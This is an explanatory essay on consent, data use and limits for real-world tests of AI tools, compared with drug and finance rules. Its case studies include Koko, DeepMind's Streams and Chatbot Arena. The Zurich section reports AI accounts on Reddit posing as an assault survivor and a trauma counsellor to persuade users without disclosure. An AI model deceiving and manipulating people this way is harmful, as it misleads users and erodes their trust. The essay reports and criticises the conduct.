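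These rules also make scope creep harder, because people consent only to the test described to them. The consent form must give the expected duration and, where appropriate, the approximate number of participants. If the triage hospital told its first patients that they were among 500 people in a three-month test, it could not honestly give the same form to a patient in the second year. Someone would have to rewrite the form, and would probably notice how much the test had changed.

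Understanding is the hardest part of consent to secure. Many participants mistakenly believe that a test is designed for their benefit, which researchers call therapeutic misconception. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist who has studied the problem since the early 1980s, described a 25-year-old graduate in a drug trial who could explain what random assignment meant. But when an interviewer asked how her medication would be chosen, she said she hoped it wouldn't be by chance, and eventually decided that it wouldn't.

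Appelbaum and his colleagues later developed a ten-question scale to measure the misconception. In 2012 they reported results from 220 people enrolled in clinical trials at four medical centres. About half held the misconception in at least one form, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*. The most common error, at 35%, was about benefit, such as the belief that a researcher's most important task was to help the participants. About a quarter thought the study would fit the treatment to their individual needs.

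Trial participants also often miss the risks. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2004) interviewed 155 participants from 40 trials for *Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials*. When asked directly, 24% could not name any risk or disadvantage of taking part. Only 13.5% named one that came from the design of the research, such as the chance of getting a placebo.

Explaining how research differs from treatment seems to reduce patients' confusion between the two. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, asked 154 patients to consider joining a hypothetical trial, and showed about half of them a 12-minute slideshow on the difference. Those who saw it had misconception scores 4.5 or 6 points lower than the others on a scale from 10 to 50 (the paper gives both figures). Researchers often worry that such explanations will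 put volunteers off. Of those who saw the slideshow, 52% would have joined, against 56% of the others. That gap could easily be chance, but with so few patients, a real drop of nearly 20 percentage points would also fit the results.

*Therapeutic misconception* is a mistake about the purpose of a test. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* distinguishes it from "misestimation", a mistake about the odds. Patients in expanded access programmes are right to think that the programmes exist to treat them, but they may still expect too much from the drug. Similarly, a patient who encounters the triage tool in its second year might assume it is part of ordinary care. That patient is right about what the hospital is using the tool for, but wrong to assume that someone has shown it works.

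### Four sets of rules

According to the FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use Questions and Answers* (2026), expanded access is treated as a clinical investigation, so the agency's consent rules apply even in an emergency unless a specific exception covers the case. Article 61 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, sets the consent requirements for AI tests in the EU.

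| | What people must learn | Who checks | How they can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded access | Purpose, duration, risks, benefits, alternatives, confidentiality and, above minimal risk, whether compensation is available for injury | An ethics board, or its chair alone for some single patients | At any time, without penalty |
| Right to Try Act | Not defined, though the patient must consent in writing | Nobody outside the company and the doctor's office | Not defined |
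| UK financial sandbox | Depends on the test; customers who join by informed consent should learn what compensation they could get | The FCA, when it agrees the testing plan | Depends on the test |
| Article 61 | Purpose, possible inconvenience, conditions, duration, rights, how to have the AI's output reversed or disregarded, and whom to contact | The authority that receives the testing plan, which may approve it by staying silent | At any time, without giving a reason or suffering any detriment |

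Expanded access has the most detailed requirements. The FDA's consent form template suggests telling patients that their condition may improve, stay the same or get worse, and that the FDA may stop the treatment because of confidential information their doctor doesn't have. In an emergency, the doctor may treat the patient before the ethics board has reviewed the case, but must notify the board within five working days.

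The Right to Try Act requires a patient's signature but doesn't say what the patient must know before signing. It also waives the FDA rules that would otherwise specify this. State law on medical consent presumably still applies, and a careful doctor would explain just as much without the FDA rules, but a doctor could satisfy the Act while explaining much less.

The sandbox relies more on compensation, which would be a poor substitute for consent at the triage hospital.

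Article 61's list of what participants must be told includes "possible inconvenience" but, surprisingly, not risks, alternative treatments or compensation. The Act's general definition of informed consent covers every aspect of the test that is relevant to a person's decision to take part, so a vendor that hid a serious risk would probably still break the law. But vendors will tend to write their consent forms from the list, so it should mention risks. Article 61 does require an explanation of how to ask for the AI's decision to be reversed or ignored, which the FDA's rules don't.

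Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* makes clear that consent to the test is also separate from consent to the use of personal data. A patient's agreement to let the tool rate their symptoms does not include permission for the vendor to train its next model on their records.

### Koko's AI-assisted messages

Koko is a free mental health service whose users send one another messages of support. In October 2022 it let them ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft their replies, which they could edit, send or reject. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that about 4,000 people received help this way and that users sent some 30,000 AI-assisted messages before Koko ended the test after a few days.

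In January 2023, Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those people wrote alone, and that response times had halved. But he added that the approach stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress and then told them about it afterward.

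Morris said this was a misunderstanding, and that the "people" were himself and his team. He said Koko explained the bot to users when they joined, and that each message carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist updated its article, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), to mention the note. But *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* still describes the advice as reaching users without their explicit knowledge or consent.

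Even if Morris is right, only the people writing replies chose to use the bot. The people asking for help learned of it from a label on the finished message, when it was too late to decline. Koko could easily have asked them beforehand whether they would accept AI-assisted replies. Its failure to ask is worse because Koko says most of the two million or more people who have used its services are adolescents.

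No ethics board reviewed the test, and Gizmodo reports that no review was required because Koko was a private service outside formal medical care. John Torous, a psychiatrist who specialises in digital mental health, told Gizmodo that anyone going beyond standard care should be extremely cautious and "overly disclose" what they are doing.

An ethics board might also have improved the evidence. Users decided when to ask for a draft, so the AI-assisted replies may have gone to different kinds of people or problems than the other replies did. A high rating doesn't show that anyone felt better the next day. Koko did at least end the test when its team found that the messages "felt kind of sterile."

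### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments there without revealing that an AI had written them. The forum's rules banned undisclosed use of AI.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes three versions of the AI. One wrote generic arguments, one imitated the forum's style, and one tailored its arguments to the person, using details such as age, gender and political orientation that another model had inferred from their past posts. The researchers say they checked every comment by hand for harmful content. Yet the AI posed as, among others, a male survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed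 to Black Lives Matter.

The AI accounts earned 137 deltas. The researchers reported success rates of 18% for tailored arguments and 17% for generic ones, compared with about 3% for human users. The 137 deltas equal less than 8% of the 1,783 comments, so these rates can't be shares of all the comments. If the figures are right, profiling people without their knowledge made the arguments barely more persuasive. The invented identities also make the result hard to interpret, because a reader may have been persuaded by a good argument or by a false story about surviving abuse.

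The researchers knew that the users had not given informed consent or agreed to donate their data, but they told the AI in its instructions that the users had done both.

#### How it got through

A university ethics committee had considered the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a single application. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow Reddit's rules. The researchers neither informed participants nor followed the rules. The university said the committee's decisions are "not legally binding", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

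The committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on people's values, but the researchers then switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee, according to the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*). This was scope creep in the use of personal data, even though the test stayed fairly small and ended after about four months.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum in late April. The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first opposed suppressing the results because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. After the public reaction, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the ethics committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future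 experiments.

It also became unclear who was responsible. The university said the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that nobody there was working on it while it ran. But the researchers had cited the university's ethics approval when they wrote to the moderators. Ethics approval gives participants very little protection if the researcher has left the university and nobody checks what happens under it.

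#### Could they have asked?

The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They had a point, since people may read a comment differently if they know an AI wrote it. Testing on a downloaded copy of the forum, as OpenAI had done, avoids the consent problem but can't show whether a live user would change their mind.

The researchers could have recruited volunteers and told them that some replies over the next few months would come from an AI, without saying which. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation, accept that researchers sometimes have to hide the exact purpose of a study, but they say participants should know from the start that they are in one.

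The moderators said they would have refused permission. That is a poor reason not to ask, because the purpose of seeking consent is to give people the chance to refuse. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers have to inform participants about potential risks, even low ones.

The experiment also affected people who never spoke to the bots. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to humans (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025)). A forum for honest argument could lose much of its value if its members lose that trust.

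### Is accepting the terms of service enough?

Morris reportedly argued that Koko did not need consent because users had signed its standard user agreement (*Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*). The agreement may work as a legal defence, but it doesn't meet the four requirements. People usually accept the terms when they join, perhaps years before anyone has thought of the test, so the terms can't describe its purpose, length or risks. Few people read the terms, and often they can refuse the test only by giving up the whole service.

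A company can improve consent without a long form by showing a short notice when the test begins and letting people keep the existing version. Someone who chose Gemini 2.5 Pro from a menu that labeled it "experimental", and who could switch back, made a real choice, even if the label explained little about the risks.

### What if the test is the only service on offer?

People with few alternatives may agree to tests they would otherwise refuse. In polling cited by KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to say they used AI tools. Some of them may be choosing between an unproven chatbot and no help.

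Consent can be valid even when people have no good alternative. Patients with appendicitis have no good alternative to treatment, and their consent to surgery is still considered valid. But a desperate person's consent is weak evidence that a test is reasonable, so someone who isn't desperate has to judge that separately. Under expanded access, the FDA and an ethics board do this, but the Right to Try Act removed both reviews.

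It also matters whether the tester caused the shortage. A drug company didn't cause its patients' cancer, but a hospital that stops offering manual triage has itself removed the alternative. Under Article 61, refusing must not lead to any detriment, so the hospital would have to keep enough nurses available to assess people who say no. If refusing sent patients to the back of the queue, consent would not be free. Keeping those nurses available is expensive, but it would also allow the hospital to return to manual triage if the tool failed.

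Emergency patients may be unable to consent. The FDA has an exception to its consent requirement for research on people in life-threatening situations, but the only exception in Article 60 of the EU AI Act is for law enforcement. A vendor testing a triage tool in the EU would therefore have to get consent from an unconscious patient's legal representative or leave the patient out of the test.

### People who cannot opt out

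Testers can't get consent from everyone who shares a road with a test car or walks past a police camera. Police can post a sign about the camera, but someone who has to pass it to reach the station can't realistically decline.

The AI Act requires consent from a test's "subjects", whom it defines as people who participate in the test. The same condition applies to vehicle tests under Article 60a. If pedestrians counted as subjects, no company could test a self-driving lorry on a public road, so the word presumably covers only the people inside the vehicle. Everyone outside it would therefore have to rely on the other safeguards.

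The FDA's exception for emergency research suggests a better approach. Before the study begins, the researchers must consult representatives of the community where it will take place and publish the plan, its risks and its expected benefits. An independent committee monitors the data, and the researchers publish the results afterwards. They must also tell each patient or the family about the study as soon as they can. A city could ask a company that wants to test driverless cars to do all of this except notify each person. On Reddit, researchers could have consulted the moderators as the community's representatives.

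Consultation is still weaker than consent, because a community can approve a test that some of its members strongly oppose. The FDA's exception also requires that the study might directly benefit the patients in it, but a pedestrian gains almost nothing from being near a test car. The risk to bystanders should therefore meet a stricter standard. For cars, a sensible standard would be that the test adds no more danger than an ordinary driver would, with compensation for anyone it injures.

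### Would ordinary product testing still be possible?

Companies that run websites and apps constantly compare two versions of a feature on different users. If each comparison needed a consent form, people would see so many that they would stop reading them. The results would also be less reliable, because those who agreed might differ from those who refused. A company can usually give an untested change to every user without asking anyone, so a strict consent rule for tests could encourage it to skip the test. Users would then get the same change, with less chance of anyone discovering that it was harmful.

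This argument is convincing for a new button colour or a different order of search results. Even the FDA accepts a version of it. Under a December 2023 rule change, an ethics board may waive consent for a study that poses no more than minimal risk, if the study would be impracticable without the waiver and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must tell participants afterwards.

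The argument fails for Koko, Zurich and the triage tool. Koko's users were asking for emotional support, some perhaps in a crisis, and Koko could easily have asked for their consent first. The Zurich researchers lied about who was speaking, profiled people and broke the rules of the community where they ran their test. With the triage tool, the hospital's freedom to introduce an unproven tool for everyone is itself the problem, so that freedom can't justify testing the tool on patients without telling them.

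A judgement of minimal risk also covers only one particular test. A chatbot that suggests recipes may need only a notice. If its developer later gives it a new model and lets it answer questions about medication, the old judgement no longer applies, and neither does any agreement people gave to the recipe version.

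## What happens to the data from a test?

The data from a test may never become evidence, in which case people took a risk and nobody learned much from it. Or a company may use the data for something the people in the test never agreed to. Weak evidence is the usual problem with unapproved drugs, but use without consent is a bigger worry with AI, because a developer can train its next model on the data.

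### Why access programmes produce weak evidence

Expanded access programmes have no control group, so researchers must compare the patients with people treated elsewhere or in the past, who may have been quite different. Hayley Belli points out in ACRP's *Real-World Data Collected from Expanded Access Programs* (2023) that patients in these programmes may be sicker, perhaps because they failed to qualify for a trial.

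Statisticians can correct for some of this. *Augmenting Treatment Arms With External Data Through Propensity‐Score Weighted Power Priors* combines data from a 132-patient trial of the skin cancer drug vemurafenib with data from an access programme that had 371 patients and looser entry rules. The method gives more weight to programme patients who resemble those in the trial, but it can only match patients on what their doctors recorded.

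Doctors often record different data. In *Generating Evidence from Expanded Access Use of Rare Disease Medicines*, Polak, Cucchi and colleagues (2022) found at least ten publications on expanded access to one prostate cancer drug, cabazitaxel, most covering a single country. Some reported only on safety, while others also covered quality of life or effectiveness.

Regulators do sometimes rely on this data. Polak, van Rosmalen and Uyl-de Groot, in *Expanded Access as a source of real-world data*, used software to search 22,506 approval documents from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for phrases such as "compassionate use", then read the matches. Up to 2018, they found 39 approvals in which at least one of the agencies had considered access data when judging whether the drug worked. The data was part of the main evidence in 13 of these and the only evidence in four. The numbers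 are rising, from about 1.2 approvals a year between 1993 and 2013 to 4.6 a year between 2014 and 2018, but they are still small. The EMA accounted for 24 of the 39, out of more than 1,100 drugs it had approved. (A company that arranges expanded access funded the study, though the documents are public and anyone could repeat the count.)

The four approvals that rested on access data alone were all for rare conditions or emergencies.

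| Treatment | Used for | Patients | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uridine triacetate | Overdose of certain cancer drugs | 135 | 97% survived, against 16% of earlier patients |
| Sodium phenylacetate and sodium benzoate | Dangerously high ammonia in the blood | 316 | 80% survived, against 48% of earlier patients |
| Cholic acid | Inherited faults in making bile acids | 85 | Bile acid levels before and after treatment |
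| Nitisinone | An inherited disorder, tyrosinaemia type 1 | 207 | An effect the regulator called obvious |

Uridine triacetate is the most convincing of these. Death rates in the convalescent plasma programme fell by 14 percentage points for reasons other than plasma, but such shifts are very unlikely to explain an 81-point gap. The 32-point gap for the ammonia treatment is weaker evidence, since general hospital care may have improved after the earlier patients were treated. Most drugs have much smaller effects, which access data can't reliably detect.

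Access data is more useful for questions that don't need a control group. When Britain was deciding whether to pay for ipilimumab, a skin cancer drug whose dose depends on body weight, officials needed to know how much of it British patients would use. The main trial had included only 55 British patients. Another 258 in an access programme used an average of 1.19 small vials, compared with 1.51 in the trial, which lowered the estimated cost.

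Some countries restrict even this kind of data collection. Polak and colleagues report that Austria forbids systematic collection of safety and efficacy data when a doctor gives an unapproved drug to a named patient, and that Sweden told them it allows no data collection at all. There is a reasonable worry behind such rules that a company able to gather evidence from an access programme has less reason to pay for a trial. But the patients take the same risk whether or not anyone records what happens to them. It would be better to collect the data and refuse to accept it as a substitute for a feasible trial.

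### What the FDA may not count

The U.S. Right to Try Act bars the FDA from using the outcome of a patient treated under the Act to delay a drug's approval or as evidence against the drug, with two exceptions. The FDA may use the outcomes if the company asks it to. It may also use an outcome if the head of the FDA centre reviewing the drug, or someone more senior, decides that the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety and justifies this to the company in writing.

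The restriction still lets the FDA count a good outcome in a drug's favour. Congress presumably meant to reassure companies that one death in a very ill patient would not ruin a drug's chances. Companies had little reason to fear this even under expanded access, where such events very rarely led the FDA to halt a drug's development.

The FDA reports that through 2024 it had not used outcomes under either exception for any drug. This doesn't prove that the rule kept important evidence out of a decision, because some of the drugs may have had no application under review. The evidence would probably have been poor anyway. Pink Sheet's *Passive Adverse Event Approach Is Key Facet Of US FDA's Right-To-Try Rule* explains that the FDA's proposed rule for annual reports would not require companies to look actively for serious adverse events. A company that didn't check on its patients might therefore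 have nothing to report.

### Who gets to read an exit report?

Exit reports from EU sandboxes stay private unless the company agrees to publication, so the published ones could make AI tests look more successful than they are. A company will probably agree if its triage tool worked well, but not if the tool missed heart attacks. The authority's annual report should cover incidents and lessons learned, which would help, but the authority only has to publish an abstract.

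Tests outside a sandbox don't produce even a private exit report. If a tool failed a test in Lyon, a hospital in Milan could run the same test on its own patients a year later without knowing about the failure.

Even officials who can read the reports may struggle to compare them. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office is supposed to collect findings from sandboxes across the EU, but Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, point out that testing tools produce results in different formats, with different measures and thresholds. The researchers have built free software that converts the results into one format, and an early version contributed to an official exit report. This should make results easier to combine, but only if companies and authorities are willing to share them.

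### Streams and 1.6 million patient records

The Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs hospitals in London, shared far more data than its test needed. In September 2015 it made an agreement with Google over Streams, an app to warn doctors about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. DeepMind, Google's AI company, was developing the app. According to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*, the agreement covered about 1.6 million partial patient records.

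The records identified the patients. They covered people who had attended the trust's hospitals or had a blood test processed in its laboratories over the previous five years, most of whom presumably had nothing wrong with their kidneys. According to a later court judgment quoted by the law firm Mills & Reeve, Google and DeepMind also had a contractual right to use the data for purposes beyond patient care, including to improve their "future commercial prospects", though this does not show that they did so.

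#### Was it direct care?

The trust said it had relied on patients' implied consent to direct care. Under this principle, a family doctor can send a patient's notes to a hospital specialist without asking for a signature, because the patient would expect it.

The National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on patient confidentiality, saw a problem with this. In *NDG Letter to ICO* (2016), written that October, she noted that the trust had also told her Streams was not yet in use and that there had only been small-scale testing of an unfinished version. In December she told the trust that implied consent was not an appropriate basis for sharing the records. She repeated this in a February 2017 letter, concluding that patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way (quoted in Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate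 legal basis, says Dame Caldicott*).

The trust's argument depended on treating a test of Streams as ordinary care, which allowed it to say that its patients had already agreed. Staff at the triage hospital did the opposite and called a deployment a pilot, but both labels made an awkward question easier to avoid.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. In a statement reprinted in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), the ICO found that the trust had not adequately told patients that their data would be part of a test. According to Mills & Reeve, the ICO also reasoned that the trust could have informed patients and asked for their consent, and that it could have tested the app with far less data.

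The second reason is especially useful for judging other tests. A developer might need several thousand records to check that an app displays blood results correctly and sends alerts to the right doctor. But a small trial of an unfinished app probably didn't need five years of records from every patient.

The ICO asked the trust to sign a formal undertaking. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would respect patient confidentiality, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Royal Free* (2017). By then doctors had been using Streams for several months. The ICO ruled against the trust because the trust had legal control of the data. DeepMind (2017) stressed that it had acted only as a "data processor" on the trust's instructions, and that the trust had already dealt with many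 of the ICO's concerns.

#### The patients' claim

Andrew Prismall, one of the patients, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone whose records the companies had received. His claim, for misuse of private information, concerned the development and commercial use of the data, not patient care. The High Court dismissed it in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024).

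Prismall had used a procedure that lets one person sue on behalf of a group without each member joining the case, but only if they all have the "same interest". He therefore had to rely on facts that were true of all 1.6 million people. Some of their records might show little more than a single minor visit, and some patients might have discussed their treatment in public, so the court could not assume that every patient had a reasonable expectation of privacy. *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (Evans, 2024) explains that reducing a claim to what everyone has in common may satisfy the "same interest" rule but leave too little for the claim to succeed.

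The courts did not rule that sharing the records was lawful. A regulator had found a breach affecting 1.6 million people, but the claim brought for all of them ended without compensation. Patients could still sue individually, but few would risk the legal costs when the sharing had caused them no obvious harm.

### What developers do with chats

The Royal Free needed a legal argument to pass its patient records to DeepMind, whereas a chatbot's developer gets records directly from users, who accept the developer's terms when they sign up.

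Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that six leading US developers train their models on what users type. Anthropic began doing this that September, using conversations with its chatbot, Claude, unless the user opts out. The study behind that article, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), examined the six companies' privacy policies. Four appeared to train on children's chats. The study also criticises developers for keeping chats indefinitely and for leaving essential information out of their policies, so even a user who reads the policy may not learn what will happen to a conversation.

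With an opt-out, the developer treats silence as agreement, which is a much lower standard than informed consent. An opt-out also combines two uses of the data that a person might want to separate. Someone who tries a preview of a new model may be happy for the developer to study where the model went wrong, but not to train later models on a conversation about their divorce. They can't tell from the word "preview" which of these will happen, so they have to find the policy and check their settings.

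### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Developers also test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, which raises questions about missing results and the use of people's data. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses, and AI companies compete hard for the top places.

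*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests and found that a few companies had been testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the score of the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main site and Google had ten. Meta released Llama 4 shortly afterwards.

Choosing the best of many scores makes a model look better than it is. Votes vary by chance, so if a developer enters ten copies of the same model, they will get slightly different scores, and the highest will usually be above the model's true level. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

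Arena's *Our Response* objected that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error. That is true, but the researchers' complaint is that a company can pick the luckier score. Arena's better argument is that new votes reduce this advantage once a model is released. By the site's own analysis, the advantage is only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and then shrinks towards zero. Arena also said that any developer could test privately if the site had capacity, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

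Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena earns money by evaluating models for AI companies. Arena responded to part of the criticism in its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. This should remove most of the luck from the final score. But Arena still gives the results of private tests only to the developer, so the public can't see how many versions did badly. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently.

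#### Who gets the conversations?

A private test also gives the developer the questions people ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Entering more versions brings in more data. When the researchers entered three private versions instead of one, their share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

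The questions are valuable for training. In one experiment, the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that the result does not show what would happen on the live site, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model. Even so, the result gives developers a good reason to want the data, since training on it might improve their scores on similar questions without making their models better overall.

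Arena is more open with its users than the Royal Free was. Arena's *FAQ* tells them that some models with codenames are unreleased, that Arena may share conversations with developers, and that they should leave out sensitive information. Arena also removes personal details before sharing. The advice is sensible but only helps people who read it before they type, and software that removes names may miss an unusual story that identifies someone.

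### What Article 59 allows

Article 59 of the EU's AI Act lets companies develop, train and test certain AI systems in a regulatory sandbox using personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. For example, a vendor could train a triage tool on a hospital's old patient records without asking each patient for permission.

The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of several areas, such as health, transport, energy or public services. The company must also need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. A project like Streams might have failed to meet that condition for most of its 1.6 million records.

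The company must also keep the records in a separate, protected environment, and its work with them must not lead to decisions that affect the people in them. It must delete the personal data when its time in the sandbox ends or the agreed retention period expires. This permission doesn't cover tests outside a sandbox, so a vendor running one needs another legal basis under data protection law to reuse old records.

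This is a reasonable compromise for a tool that could save lives and can't be built any other way. But the company can keep the model after deleting the records, and the model may retain some of their information.

### Why training data is hard to take back

A person who leaves an EU test can ask the vendor to delete their personal data, but leaving does not undo what the vendor has already done with it. The vendor can delete the file and recalculate the results if it has only used the data to check the model's answers, but deletion is much harder if it has trained the model on the data.

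During training, a model makes a prediction from each example, and the training software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. There may be billions of weights. One patient's record may have changed a huge number of them by tiny amounts, and every later adjustment built on those changes. No single part of the model contains the record, so the developer can't find and delete it like a row in a database.

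The surest remedy is to retrain the model from a point before it was trained on the record. This may take an afternoon for a small hospital model, but it could cost millions of dollars for a large chatbot, and no developer will spend that each time one user changes their mind. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. It is hard to prove that these methods have worked, because a model that no longer reveals a detail in answer to one question may still reveal it when someone words the question differently.

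Removing names from the data protects people, but it can make their records impossible to find later. If Arena has stripped the personal details from a conversation and sent it to three developers, the developers may not be able to tell whose it was. And once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't retrain the copies on other people's computers.

A developer can avoid most of this by keeping test data out of training until the test is over and people have had time to withdraw.

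## Which limits keep an AI test from becoming a launch?

A test is least likely to become a launch if it ends automatically unless someone outside the company agrees to extend it after seeing how people fared with and without the AI. Other limits help, but a company can avoid most of them if it alone decides whether to continue the test.

A test small enough to be plainly a test will usually miss rare harms. Finding them may require involving as many people as a launch would, and no limit removes this difficulty.

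### What carries over from drugs and finance

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the regulatory sandbox used in finance to Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled the idea on clinical trials.

Drug and finance tests have natural limits that AI tests mostly lack. A drug maker has to manufacture every dose and usually can't profit before approval, so it often refuses early access. Small financial firms can struggle to find enough customers to test on. An AI developer can add 10,000 users in a day at little cost, and it usually wants them, because wide use brings in data and discourages people from trying a rival. AI tests therefore need written limits to replace the ones that cost and scarcity place on drug and finance tests.

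A model can also change during the test, and its mistakes can hurt people who never chose to use it, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Money can't always make up for that harm. By contrast, a drug's side effects mostly fall on the patient, and a bank can often repay a customer's losses.

Software developers can enforce some limits more easily than drug companies can. They can record every output, choose at random who gets the tool, lock it on a set date and switch it off within hours.

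Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether the most advanced models should need a licence that depends on required experiments, as new drugs do. They found that this approach fits AI poorly in several ways. The product is hard to define when several companies build and supply one system, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the possible harms, and a harm may spread well beyond the first user. They thought better testing methods and experience with other AI rules could solve some of these problems.

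The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, was more favourable. It compared foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products run) with the medical devices the FDA classes as highest-risk, and recommended that developers show their models are safe before release. Its most useful point is that an approval step works best once people can identify a risk but before the risk can spread. With a general-purpose model that moment may never come, because some risks appear only after millions of people have found their own uses for it.

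AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that the FDA's methods suit specific uses of AI best and could be unworkable for the underlying models. The same seems true of limits on tests. A hospital can set precise limits for a triage tool because the patient group is known, an alternative already exists, and doctors can recognise the tool's errors. Limits are harder to set for a chatbot because its developer can't list in advance what people will ask it.

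### Caps on users, and what a small test can miss

Even if a test finds no harm in *n* cases, the true rate of harm may be above zero. If each case independently has a chance *p* of harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often take the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*, as the highest rate still consistent with the result.

| Cases with no harm | The true rate could still be | People harmed at that rate among 40,000 |
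|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | 4 |

So the triage hospital could have tested the AI on 500 patients for three months without seeing any harm, and still gone on to harm 240 people over the next two years. To rule out a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, it would have needed to test 30,000 patients, ten times the upper size of an ordinary phase 3 drug trial.

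Even these figures are optimistic. If staff notice only half of the harms, the true rate could be twice as high. If one patient comes to harm, the hospital needs about 47,000 cases, not 30,000, to rule out the same one-in-10,000 rate. The calculation also covers only patients like those in the test. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so a test on English-speaking patients, however large, could miss a fault that affects everyone who describes their symptoms in Polish.

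A cap on the number of patients should depend on which harm the test is meant to detect and how rare that harm might be. This makes the cap harder to raise, because anyone who wants more patients has to explain what the extra ones will reveal. The convalescent plasma programme raised its cap without adding a control group.

A company can also keep to a cap but defeat its purpose by counting hospitals or accounts instead of people, since one hospital account may cover tens of thousands of patients. The cap should include everyone the system's output affects, even people who never log in. Nobody can count everyone affected by a car or a street camera, so a limit on miles or hours is more practical for those systems.

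### Growing in stages

The usual answer is to expand in steps and decide before each one whether to continue. Suppose the hospital has treated 100 patients without harm and goes straight to 30,000. The true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate about 900 of the next 29,900 patients would be harmed. If the hospital goes to 500 instead, the same rate would mean about 12 harmed patients among the next 400, and the hospital could stop there. If nobody is harmed, the highest plausible rate falls to 0.6%. Expanding to 3,000 could then harm about 15 patients and, if it harmed none, expanding to 30,000 could harm about 27.

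If a test with no observed harm grows to *k* times its size, the next stage could harm up to about 3(*k* − 1) people, however large the test already is. Doubling the test could harm up to about three people, and a tenfold increase up to about 27. An authority could use this to choose the size of each step, and might allow only doubling when the harm is a missed heart attack but a tenfold increase when it is a rash from acne cream.

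Testing in stages works only if harm shows up before the decision on the next stage. It would protect triage patients, whose outcomes the hospital can check within weeks, but not customers who get bad pension advice, because their losses may not show up in time.

A staged test also needs someone who can refuse the next stage, as the state can in Utah's prescribing pilots. Companies can avoid needing permission by fitting their product into a category that doesn't require it, as Tesla did by describing its software as driver assistance. A regulator can also grant permission too readily, or let its silence count as approval. Agreeing in advance on what results will justify the next stage helps, because an official who approves the stage on weaker results then has to explain why.

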